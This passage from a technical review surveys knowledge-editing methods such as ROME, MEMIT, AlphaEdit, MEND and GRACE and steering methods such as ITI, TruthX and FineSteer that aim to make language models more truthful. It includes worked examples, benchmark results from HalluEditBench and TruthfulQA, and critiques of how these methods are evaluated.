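In the two-dimensional example, with *C*₀ = diag(1, 4) and the same single fact, the change has the rows (0.89, 0.22) and (0, 0). The edited key now returns about (2.11, 1), so its output has moved by 1.11 of the intended 2 units. In exchange, the common key's output moves by 0.22 and the rare key's by 0.89, each a little over half as far as under ROME.

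MEMIT also spreads each correction over several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at layer 8, at the last token of the subject. It then works upwards from layer 3 and asks each layer to close part of the gap that remains:

(remaining gap) / (*L* − *l* + 1)

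where *l* is the current layer and *L* is the last one, here layer 8. Layer 3 aims to close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 all of the rest. After changing each layer, MEMIT runs the model again, because a change lower down alters the keys that the higher layers receive. It also gives the higher layers a chance to make up for a shortfall below. Meng and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that smaller changes to the weights make edits more robust.

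### AlphaEdit

In MEMIT's formula, λ sets the balance between storing a new fact and preserving the old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid this trade-off by restricting the directions in which an edit can act. If *K*₀ contains the keys of the facts to preserve, a change Δ with Δ*K*₀ = 0 leaves their values unchanged. They call the directions that satisfy this condition the null space of *K*₀.

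To find it, they break *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ into eigenvectors, which are directions that do not overlap, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the preserved keys use it. They collect the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero in a matrix *Û* and compute *P* = *ÛÛ*ᵀ. Multiplying any change by *P* removes the part that would affect a preserved key. With this restriction, the update becomes

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

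where *K*ₚ holds the keys of facts inserted in earlier rounds, so that new edits do not undo previous ones. The identity matrix *I* comes from a penalty on large changes. A developer computes *P* once and can reuse it for every later edit.

In the two-dimensional layer, AlphaEdit's guarantee prevents any edit. The stored keys use both directions, so the null space is empty and *P* is zero. If no stored key used the first direction, so that *C* = diag(0, 4), AlphaEdit's change would have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The output for the key (0, 1) would stay the same. The edited key would return (2, 1), only halfway to its target, because of the penalty on large changes.

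A real layer has few directions that no key uses. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and treat any value below 0.01 as zero. This leaves room for edits but makes the protection approximate. The protection also depends on how well their sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia represents everything else the model should keep.

AlphaEdit's benefit over MEMIT depends on the model. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.6%, which left little room for improvement. These figures come from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Meng and colleagues created it so that a model could not pass the test just because it already considered the new answer likely.

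Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment with the original code and obtained nearly the same scores for edited facts on all three original models. The method also scored 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B, but only 45% on Gemma 2 2B. They suspect the low score comes from a normalisation step that Gemma 2 applies after the MLP. AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the output of *W* goes straight into the residual stream, but this step rescales it first.

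AlphaEdit also scored only 49% on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to Phi-3 merging matrices that other models keep separate, but that explanation is doubtful because Phi-3 preferred the false answer 46% of the time even before any edit, compared with 8–22% for the other unedited models. A rate so close to chance suggests that the test didn't measure Phi-3's knowledge properly. Even on the models where AlphaEdit works, its scores had dropped sharply by the 5,000th edit.

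### Learned editors, fine-tuning and side memories

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists locate-then-edit as one of four families of editing methods. The others train an editor, add parameters to the model, or keep an external memory.

#### MEND

MEND, from 2021, is the best-known learned editor. Ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact follows a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to make the new answer more likely, but this tends to change other answers as well. MEND passes the gradient through a small second network that turns it into a more selective change. Developers train this network beforehand on many sample edits, rewarding changes that produce the new answer and leave unrelated answers alone. A full gradient is as large as the matrix it would change, so the network works on the much smaller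 vectors from which the gradient is built.

MEND learns how to edit, so its results depend on its training data. When Meng and colleagues tested it on factual questions with GPT-2 XL, a version trained on Wikipedia text reached an efficacy of 75.9%, while a version trained on the same type of question reached 99.4%. But when they trained MEND on CounterFact, its edits spread to almost every similar subject. The correct answer remained more likely than the new one for only 5.5% of prompts about those subjects, down from 78.1% before editing.

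MEND also handles long series of edits poorly. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, Llama 3 answered less than 1% of edited questions correctly after 2,000 edits with MEND. This is probably partly because MEND's editing network learned to edit the original weights, and each edit moves the model further from them.

#### FT-L and FT-M

In fine-tuning, a developer trains one layer until the model gives the new answer, without needing an equation or a second network. FT-L, which Meng and colleagues write as FT+L, limits how far each weight can move. In their tests on GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning without a limit carried the new answer over to 87.9% of paraphrases, but the correct answer stayed ahead for only 40.4% of prompts about similar subjects. With the limit, these figures were 48.7% and 70.3%. ROME scored 96.4% and 75.4%. Limiting the size of the change weakens the correction as well as reducing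 the damage, whereas ROME's formula targets the change at one subject's key.

FT-M changes the training objective. The model reads the question followed by the new answer, and a mask (the M in the name) restricts the training error to the answer's tokens. This is close to how developers ordinarily fine-tune a model on questions and answers.

#### WISE

WISE, from 2024, leaves the original weights in place. It copies the second MLP matrix of one layer and trains the corrections into the copy, which serves as a side memory. For each question, WISE compares the outputs of the two matrices. A large difference suggests that the question concerns an edited fact, so the model uses the copy. Otherwise, it uses the original matrix.

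This protects unrelated answers as long as the comparison sends each question to the right matrix. If a rephrased question looks too unfamiliar, the model gives the old answer, even though the side memory holds the new one. The developer can remove all the corrections by deleting the copy. Ren and colleagues classify WISE as a method that adds parameters. They classify GRACE as an external memory, since it stores activations instead of a second matrix.

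### Does it matter where the model stores a fact?

ROME and MEMIT edit the middle layers because of results from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues supported this choice by applying ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. However, this comparison averaged over many facts, so it doesn't show whether tracing a particular fact reveals where to edit it.

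In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, some as high as layers 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to replace each fact at nine layers and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

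Tracing did not reliably show where to edit, since edits generally worked no better at layers with a stronger tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

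ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most edits succeeded and tracing had little variation left to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning, and they tried strengthening and erasing facts as well as replacing them. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tests with paraphrases, neighbouring subjects and a second model led to the same conclusion.

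Tracing did best in a task that closely resembles it, where the researchers added noise to the subject, as in the corrupted run, and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Even in this task, with fine-tuning, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did. The experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so the results may not hold for today's much larger models.

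One reply is that the original theory did not require each fact to have its own layer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well. If so, an edit at layer 6 can succeed even if tracing places the fact at layer 18. But this defence also removes the reason to trace each fact before editing it.

Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that a strong enough addition to the residual stream at one layer may override what several other layers contribute. They admit that this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, which suggests that where information enters should matter. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

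Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "where a fact is stored", which can mean that a probe (a small trained classifier) can read the fact from a layer's activations, that restoring or disrupting those activations changes the answer, as in causal tracing, or that changing the layer's weights replaces the fact. Each of these findings needs its own evidence. A successful edit at layer 6 shows that layer 6 can change the answer, but researchers must try the same method at other layers, with the same limits on the change, to show that layer 6 is the best place to edit. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing poorly predicts which layers can be edited successfully.

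A developer can edit a fact without causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies knowledge editing to moral judgements, skips tracing and uses ROME at the default layer in the EasyEdit toolkit. If the default does not suit a new model, testing edits at several layers is a more direct way to choose one than causal tracing.

The dispute matters more for what remains of the old fact after an edit. Yan and colleagues conclude from analyzing keys and values that an edit adds a new value to counter the old one without erasing it. If other layers also hold the old fact, editing one layer leaves those copies in place too. A model edited to name Pachocki may then name Sutskever again when a question's wording produces a key too far from *k*∗.

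## How does representation editing shift a model towards true answers?

Most representation editing starts from a pattern in the model's activations, rather than from a fact that someone has looked up, as knowledge editing does. When a model processes a mixture of true and false statements, a small classifier can often identify the true ones from the activations. Steering methods also assume that pushing the activations towards the "true" side will make the model's own answers true. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguishes the claim that truth can be read from the activations from the stronger claim that changing them will change the answer in the intended way.

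### Truth directions

The classifier is a probe. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in an activation vector *x* by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

P(true) = sigmoid(*θ* · *x*)

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The learned weights *θ* form a vector with as many entries as *x*, so they define a direction in activation space. Moving *x* along this direction raises the probe's estimated probability that the statement is true. If one direction works for many kinds of statement, researchers call it a truth direction.

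In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA 7B to classify whether the answer following a question was true. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. When the model generated its own answers to the same questions, only about 32% were truthful. Li and colleagues put the gap between probe accuracy and generation accuracy at about 40 percentage points and interpret it as knowledge that the model has but does not express.

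The size of the gap between probe accuracy and generation accuracy is misleading because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Random guessing would give a probe 50% accuracy, but there is no such baseline for a model writing an answer. A probe also classifies answers supplied to it, as in a multiple-choice test, so its success does not prove that the model could have produced the right answer.

Truth directions are also less universal than early results suggested. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models tend to have clearer ones, especially for negated statements. Where a direction exists, a probe trained on simple statements can also work on logical combinations of them and on answers to questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the directions are reliable mainly for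 recalled facts and fail when a model has to compute and store intermediate results to judge a statement. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) examines how added context changes the direction.

A developer can use a probe without steering the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* explores using a probe to decide which answers to withhold from the user. This requires only that the probe detect errors.

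Steering works only if the direction affects what the model does. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a test in which a model answers "Yes" or "No" to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The researchers add a candidate direction while the model judges a false statement, and remove it while the model judges a true one. If the direction controls the judgement, the model should switch to "Yes" for the false statement and "No" for the true one.

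Both of those new answers would be wrong. Adding a "truth" direction in this test makes the model accept a falsehood, because the direction represents "this statement is true" rather than "answer truthfully". To make a model more truthful, the vector has to act while the model is writing and make it continue as it would in a true answer. Researchers have to test this different effect on generated answers.

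### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues ran such a test with a method called Inference-Time Intervention (ITI). They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. For example, one question asks what scholars once thought about the shape of the Earth, and the reference answer is that it was round. The questions cover 38 categories, and each comes with several true and several false answers.

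#### How it works

1. The researchers attach each question to each of its answers, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs. They run the model on every pair and record the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. They train a probe on each head with four fifths of the pairs, test it on the rest, and select the heads with the most accurate probes. In the main experiments they chose 48 of the model's 1,024 heads.
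3. For each selected head, they subtract the average output for false answers from the average output for true ones. The result, scaled to length one, is the head's direction *θ*.
4. They measure the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along *θ*, so that a head whose outputs vary widely gets a larger push.
5. While the model answers a new question, they add the scaled direction to the selected heads' outputs, and repeat this for every token it generates.

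With ITI, the attention heads' contribution to the residual stream at one layer becomes

*a* = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ + ασᵢ*θ*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is the output of head *i*, and the matrix *Q*ᵢ converts it to the length of the residual stream. For heads outside the selection, *θ*ᵢ is zero. The number α sets the strength, and Li and colleagues settled on 15. This moves each selected head by 15 standard deviations along its direction, far outside its usual range, although the other heads are left alone.

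The probes only select the heads. For the push, the difference between averages worked better than the probe's own weights. At the best strength for each, the difference between averages raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's weights raised it to 34.8%. A random direction gave 31.2%, so an arbitrary disturbance does not explain the gain. The results also support Huang's distinction, since the direction that best separated true answers from false ones was not the best one for changing answers.

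#### Results on TruthfulQA

The table shows the scores before and after ITI. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA 7B that other developers fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers used only 5% of the questions to find the directions for LLaMA. For Alpaca and Vicuna, they used half the questions at a time and tested on the other half.

| Model | Truthful answers | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
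|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

The second column of scores is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well just by replying "I have no comment". The last column shows how often the model gives the true answer the highest probability in a list of possible answers.

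ITI doubled Alpaca's score for written answers but raised its multiple-choice score by only about four points. If the vector worked mainly by making the model favour true statements over false ones, both scores should have risen substantially. Much of the gain in written answers probably comes from the kind of answer the model writes, such as a more cautious one, though the experiments do not settle this. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 graded the written answers, and a check by human graders found that these models slightly overestimated truthfulness.

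Putting example questions and truthful answers in LLaMA's prompt gave it a combined score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for ITI. Using both methods gave 51.4%.

Li and colleagues also applied the directions they had found on TruthfulQA, unchanged, to three other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. In all three tests, the model chose between given answers rather than writing its own. The gains are modest, but they suggest that the directions are not entirely specific to TruthfulQA.

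#### Choosing the strength

As α grows, the combined score first rises and then falls. A stronger push makes more answers truthful but also makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often. For Vicuna, the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score.

Li and colleagues have no theory that predicts the best strength α or the best number of heads. They recommend that users find α by trial and error and set it higher where a false answer would do more harm than an unhelpful one. Li and colleagues also tried pushing every head, but the best combined score was 35.4%, about seven points below the result with selected heads.

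### Separating truth from everything else

ITI belongs to a group of methods that derive a vector from contrasting examples. The simplest, activation addition, uses a single pair of opposite prompts. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the difference in activations over many pairs, which reduces the effect of irrelevant differences within any one pair. It adds the resulting vector to the residual stream instead of to selected heads. Representation engineering, a broader programme from 2023, uses contrasting prompts to monitor and control concepts such as honesty in a model's activations.

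The average difference between true and false examples can reflect features other than truth. If the true answers in the examples tend to be longer, more hesitant or about different topics, the vector will also push the model towards those traits.

*TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) is designed to separate truthfulness from meaning before steering the model. Zhang, Yu and Feng train an auto-encoder, a network that translates a vector into another form and back, to split each activation into a part for meaning and a part for truthfulness. They train it on pairs of texts with similar meaning but opposite truthfulness, and on pairs that are equally truthful but differ in meaning. While the model answers, TruthX shifts only the truthfulness part and translates the result back into a change to the activation.

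The TruthX paper reports that the method raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA by an average of 20% across 13 models. Editing a single vector could also make a model hallucinate. This shows that the vector affects the answers, but it is weaker evidence that the vector represents truth, because there are many ways to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Like ITI, TruthX has settings to tune. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) reused TruthX on Llama 2 7B, editing ten layers with a strength of 4.5, the best values the TruthX paper had reported for the multiple-choice test.

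#### When true and false cases overlap

Even a good direction does not completely separate true cases from false ones, so the edit also unnecessarily disturbs models that would have answered correctly. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in models solving mathematics problems. Reasoning that was going right received a push 39.4% as strong as reasoning that was going wrong.

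Their method, DynaSteer, corrects the direction with Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical technique. If δ is the difference between the averages for true and false cases, and Σ is the covariance within each group, the corrected direction is

*w* = Σ⁻¹δ

The covariance measures how much the activations vary for reasons unrelated to truth. Suppose the averages differ by δ = (1, 1), and within each group the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. Then *w* = (1, 0.25), which gives the noisier number a quarter of the other's weight. The two averages lie 0.89 standard deviations apart along δ and 1.12 apart along *w*. ROME multiplies a key by *C*⁻¹ for a similar reason.

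DynaSteer also differs from ITI in how it computes directions and when it intervenes. A probe on individual tokens predicted whether the reasoning would end in a correct answer only about 55% of the time, which fits the finding that truth directions become unreliable when a model has to compute something. Probes at the ends of sentences were more than 69% accurate, and sorting the sentences into clusters and training a probe for each raised accuracy to about 78%. DynaSteer therefore computes one direction per cluster. Only when the model's next-token probabilities show high uncertainty does it discard the sentence and have the model write it again, with vectors in these directions added.

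On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 69.2% to 74.8%. Steering with the plain difference between averages instead of the corrected direction also raised accuracy, to 72.6%. This result counts against Wang and colleagues' argument that steering with the plain difference does more harm than good on balance.

Li and colleagues' comparison of directions suggests the opposite. A trained probe, like Fisher's method, looks for the direction that best separates the two groups, and in ITI that direction did worse than the plain difference. The methods differ in many ways, so either result may depend on the details. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, so it is unknown whether their correction helps with factual questions.

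### A vector for each question

ITI and CAA shift the model's activations in the same direction whatever the question. But a false answer can come from a popular misconception, a confusion between two people or a faulty inference, and the same shift may not correct all of these errors.

*TruthFlow* (2025) describes a method that generates a correction vector for each question from the model's representation of that question. A network generates the vector after training with flow matching, a technique for learning to move points gradually from one distribution to another. In this case, the network learns to move from representations that accompany hallucinated answers to those that accompany truthful ones.

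Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, build the vector from a stock of ready-made ones. For each training question, they subtract the activations for an undesired answer from those for a preferred answer. They group these differences into clusters and keep the centre of each cluster, *c*ⱼ, as a prototype. The vector for a question with representation *h* is then

*v*(*h*) = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*h*)*c*ⱼ + *U*β(*h*)

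The weights *a*ⱼ(*h*) determine how much of each prototype goes into the mixture. The second term makes a smaller adjustment along the columns of *U*, the main directions in which the training differences vary. FineSteer learns to compute *a* and β from the question, but the prototypes stay fixed.

Weng and colleagues compared several methods on TruthfulQA, with GPT-4 judging whether each written answer was true.

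| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 45.5% | 48.4% |
| ITI | 50.4% | 47.9% |
| CAST | 50.3% | 48.2% |
| TruthFlow | 54.8% | 49.9% |
| FineSteer | 62.4% | 54.3% |

The two methods that compute a vector for each question score highest on both models. On Qwen2.5, ITI and CAST score slightly below the unsteered model. The benefit of steering evidently depends on the model, since FineSteer gains 17 points on Llama 3 but only 6 on Qwen2.5.

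These figures come from the method's own developers. Weng and colleagues report the GPT-4 score and BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares an answer with reference answers, but not the share of informative answers. Li and colleagues had shown that steering can raise truthfulness by making a model less informative, which could explain part of the improvement.

Computing a fresh vector adds almost no running time. FineSteer took 40.43 milliseconds per token, compared with 40.38 for a method with a fixed vector.

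### Steering only some questions

A developer can also limit the damage from steering by switching it off where it isn't needed. Conditional activation steering (CAST) compares the activations for a prompt with a condition vector, which represents a type of request, and adds the steering vector only if the two are similar enough. CAST was first used to make models refuse particular categories of request, but the same check can control a vector that steers a model towards true answers.

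FineSteer's gate works similarly. Weng and colleagues collect questions that call for steering and find the few directions along which those questions' representations vary most. For a new question, they compute what share of its representation's squared distance from the average lies along those directions. They apply the full push when the share is high and shrink it towards zero when the share is low.

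The gate made little difference to truthfulness. Qwen2.5 scored 54.3% with it and 54.8% without it. The gate is useful because it protects the model's other abilities. Accuracy on school mathematics was 95% with the gate and 34% without it, though these tests of general ability used vectors designed to make the model resist harmful requests.

A gate of this type recognises a kind of question. It can learn that a question resembles those in TruthfulQA, but not whether the model is about to answer it wrongly. DynaSteer's gate comes closer to this. It measures how far the current activation lies below the average for correct reasoning and sets the strength to

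η = α · tanh(max(0, (μ − *w* · *h*)/σ))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *w* · *h* in correct cases. An activation gets no push if its *w* · *h* is at or above the mean. Otherwise, the push grows with the distance below the mean, and the tanh function keeps it from exceeding α. The gate can only be as accurate as the direction *w*, so it doesn't change a confident error whose activations look like those of a correct answer.

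### Training a model towards truthful representations

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Representation Engineering* that a steering vector derived from a limited set of examples may overfit them, and that its effect depends on carefully chosen settings. Their own method, ARE, uses a second network to score the model's representations while training the model to score well.

For the hallucination experiments, the researchers took 500 general instructions and added "Please give a truthful answer" to half of them. They trained a small network, the discriminator, to tell from the language model's representations whether a prompt included this addition. They then trained the language model so that the discriminator classified all its representations as "truthful". Because the first discriminator may have relied on superficial signs, they retrained it on the changed model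 and repeated both steps until the discriminator could no longer tell the two groups apart.

On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, ARE raised the share of right answers from 30.4% to 52.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 40.5% to 60.1% for Mistral 7B. ITI reached 36.8% for Llama and 45.2% for Mistral, while asking for a truthful answer in the prompt gave 34.3% and 46.0%. The training examples contained no corrected facts, so the improvement probably comes from changing how the models use what they had already stored.

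ARE changes the model's weights by training a set of small added matrices. It is therefore a form of fine-tuning that targets representations, like the procedure of Wu and colleagues. The finished model needs no intervention while it answers, but the developer cannot adjust the strength of the edit from one question to the next.

### The two-dimensional example again

The small layer used to explain ROME shows how steering and a weight edit differ. Before any edit, the layer returns each key unchanged, and the aim is to make the key (1, 1) return (3, 1). ROME changes the matrix, while steering adds the difference, (2, 0), to the output.

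A gate can restrict the addition to keys that point in nearly the same direction as (1, 1). In the last column of the table, the gate opens only if the cosine of the angle between a key and (1, 1) is at least 0.9. The table also includes a new key, (1, 0.3), which stands for a rephrasing of the edited question.

| Key | Before | ROME | Vector added to every output | Vector with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
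| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1), the common key | (0, 1) | (0.4, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0), the rare key | (1, 0) | (2.6, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0.3), a rephrased question | (1, 0.3) | (2.72, 0.3) | (3, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) |

All three methods correct the edited key. Without a gate, the vector moves the common key by 2, while ROME moves it by 0.4. The total squared disturbance over the five stored keys is 20 for the ungated vector and 3.2 for ROME.

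The gate reduces that disturbance to zero but also blocks the correction for the rephrased question, whose key has a cosine of 0.88. ROME applies 86% of the correction to this key. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would let the rephrased question through and still exclude the other two keys, whose cosines are 0.71. In a real model, keys for different subjects can overlap more than keys for two names of the same subject, so there may be no threshold that separates them.

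In this example, the vector (2, 0) encodes one answer, so moving any other output does damage. A general truth vector, such as ITI's, is meant to move other outputs when their answers are wrong. ITI therefore doesn't need a gate that recognises a single question, but a method that stores one fact as a vector does.

### Facts stored as activation changes

GRACE stores a vector for each corrected fact and applies it only to a narrow range of inputs. To correct the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, a developer runs the question through the model and saves the activation at one chosen layer as a key. An optimisation procedure then searches for a vector, called the value, that makes the model answer "Jakub Pachocki" when substituted for the layer's output. The key and value form one entry in GRACE's codebook.

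Each key also has a radius. When a later question produces an activation within that radius, the model continues with the stored value. Otherwise, the layer works as before. If a new correction falls close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE can enlarge the radius to cover both. If the answers differ, it shrinks the radii so that they do not overlap. The radius has the same role as the threshold in the two-dimensional example. A small radius leaves the answers to other questions unchanged but misses rephrased versions of the edited question.

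ROME begins with the same kind of search, but then writes the key and the value into the matrix *W*, which also holds everything else the layer stores, whereas GRACE keeps them in a separate list.

REACT, a 2025 method, also uses steering vectors. For each edit, it computes a "belief shift" vector from the model's responses to contrasting prompts about the fact. It adds the vector only when a trained classifier judges that the context calls for the edit. This is meant to keep an edited model from giving the new answer where it does not belong. For example, a model edited to name Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist might also name him when asked who runs the company's finances. The REACT paper reports that the method reduces such errors.

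SAKE is designed to prevent edits from failing when a prompt is reworded. It represents a fact as a set of prompts, including paraphrases and questions about the fact's logical consequences. It then uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for mapping one distribution onto another, to shift the activations for these prompts towards those associated with the new fact. The SAKE paper reports that these edits are more robust than those made by earlier knowledge-editing methods.

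REACT and SAKE, like GRACE, are knowledge-editing methods that work by changing the model's representations. All three can introduce a fact the model never learned, because someone supplies the right answer for each fact.

The boundary between representation editing and knowledge editing is also unclear because a representation edit can be saved in a model's parameters. ITI adds the same vector at a given layer for every token, so a developer can compute it once and save it as a bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output. Li and colleagues give the formula for this and released a version of Llama 2 7B with the change built in, which needs no special software to steer it.

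## Does knowledge editing correct real hallucinations?

Editing methods scored close to 100% in early tests, but those scores do not measure how many hallucinations the methods corrected, because the models could already answer many of the test questions. Huang and colleagues showed this with Llama 2 7B on three datasets commonly used to test editing.

| Accuracy of Llama 2 7B | WikiData-recent | ZsRE | WikiBio |
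|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 47.40% | 37.49% | 61.35% |
| After FT-L | 56.30% | 53.82% | 66.70% |
| After MEMIT | 97.10% | 95.86% | 94.68% |
| After ROME | 97.37% | 96.86% | 95.91% |
| After FT-M | 100.00% | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| After LoRA | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. FT-L's edits raised the WikiBio score by only about five points from the first row of the table, to 66.70%, so they were less successful than the final score alone suggests.

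### How HalluEditBench collects errors

Huang and colleagues collected verified errors for HalluEditBench from three models. In September 2024 they took 143,557 triplets, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The triplets covered 26 topics in nine domains such as art, health and technology. They discarded triplets with the same subject and relation but different objects, because these lead to questions with many right answers, such as "Which country has diplomatic relations with Canada?" They turned the rest into questions and put them to the models. Llama 2 7B answered 12,619 wrongly, Llama 3 8B 13,210 and Mistral 7B 14,366. The benchmark uses a sample of about 2,000 errors per model.

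The researchers then tried to correct these errors with seven methods: FT-L, FT-M, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, in-context editing and GRACE. GPT-4o wrote the additional questions for testing each correction, and the researchers checked their quality by hand.

The benchmark measures efficacy, generalisation, portability, locality and robustness. To test robustness, the researchers challenge the model's answer to the edited question for up to ten turns, with messages such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong." They interpret a "Yes" reply as the model standing by its answer, and the score is the share of "Yes" replies in each turn.

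HalluEditBench selects facts that a model gets wrong on one wording of a question, so a wrong answer can mean either that the model lacks the fact (an encoding failure) or that it has the fact but doesn't produce it (a recall failure). The unedited models answered some of the other questions about the same facts correctly. Guessing explains part of this, since some of those questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice. But Kim and colleagues found that small models can often give an answer they had missed when the question is reworded, so some of the facts were probably in the weights already. The scores therefore do not show whether editing works better for facts that the model lacks or for facts that it fails to recall.

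### What the edits corrected

FT-M had scored almost 100% on the older datasets, but its efficacy on verified errors was only around 60% for Llama 2 and Mistral. MEMIT's scores dropped similarly. Across the three models, the ranking from lowest to highest efficacy was generally FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, in-context editing and GRACE. The two methods that preserve the original weights therefore ranked highest, though in-context editing has an advantage because the prompt contains the answer.

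A high efficacy score did not mean that the model could use the correction to answer other questions. GRACE had the highest efficacy score, yet its generalisation scores were lower than those of the unedited models for every type of question. This may be because a stored value fitted to one question also affects related questions that need a different kind of answer. For example, if a model replies with the correct name, "Jakub Pachocki", to a yes-or-no question about OpenAI's chief scientist, its answer is wrong. FT-L and LoRA also lowered the generalisation scores for some types of question. Only in-context editing improved them more than slightly.

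Some editing methods aim to make corrections carry over better, including Yan and colleagues' module for matching keys. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, SGR-Edit, consistently improves efficacy and generalisation for medical facts. Neither method was among the seven in HalluEditBench.

Most editing methods also lowered the models' scores on questions that require two to six steps of reasoning. In-context editing raised the scores, but only marginally.

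Side effects on questions about the same subject were large. On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and in-context editing changed more than 60% of the answers (a locality score below 40%). FT-M kept about 80% of Mistral's answers, although it was one of the weaker methods on efficacy. The results also varied by domain and model. In-context editing kept nearly 80% of Llama 3's answers about places but only about 50% of those about art. In the business domain, FT-L scored around 60% on Llama 2 and almost zero on Mistral. The scores do not measure how many right answers became wrong.

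Resistance to contradiction depended heavily on the model. On Llama 2, all methods' scores fell sharply as the challenges continued. On Llama 3 and Mistral, the scores of ROME and MEMIT stayed relatively high and almost constant, while in-context editing and GRACE scored low. This is an argument for changing the weights, though LoRA, which also changes the model's effective weights, did not have the same advantage. The score may also partly reflect how readily a model says "Yes".

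### Tests that give away the answer

Another flaw in the older tests affects even questions that the model had answered wrongly. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers were testing edits with teacher forcing, which developers use to stabilise training. In teacher forcing, the software replaces each token the model chose with the correct one before the model predicts the next. Normally, a model continues from its own words, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer.

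They illustrate the problem with the song "If I Were a Boy", whose writers are BC Jean and Toby Gad. An edited model might answer "Beyoncé is the writer". Under teacher forcing, the model still begins with "Beyoncé", but the software replaces this with "BC", which makes "Jean" easy to predict. The model gets three of the five tokens right and scores 60%, although by itself it would have named the wrong person. The software also stops the answer at the length of the correct one, so anything false the model would have added after that does not count.

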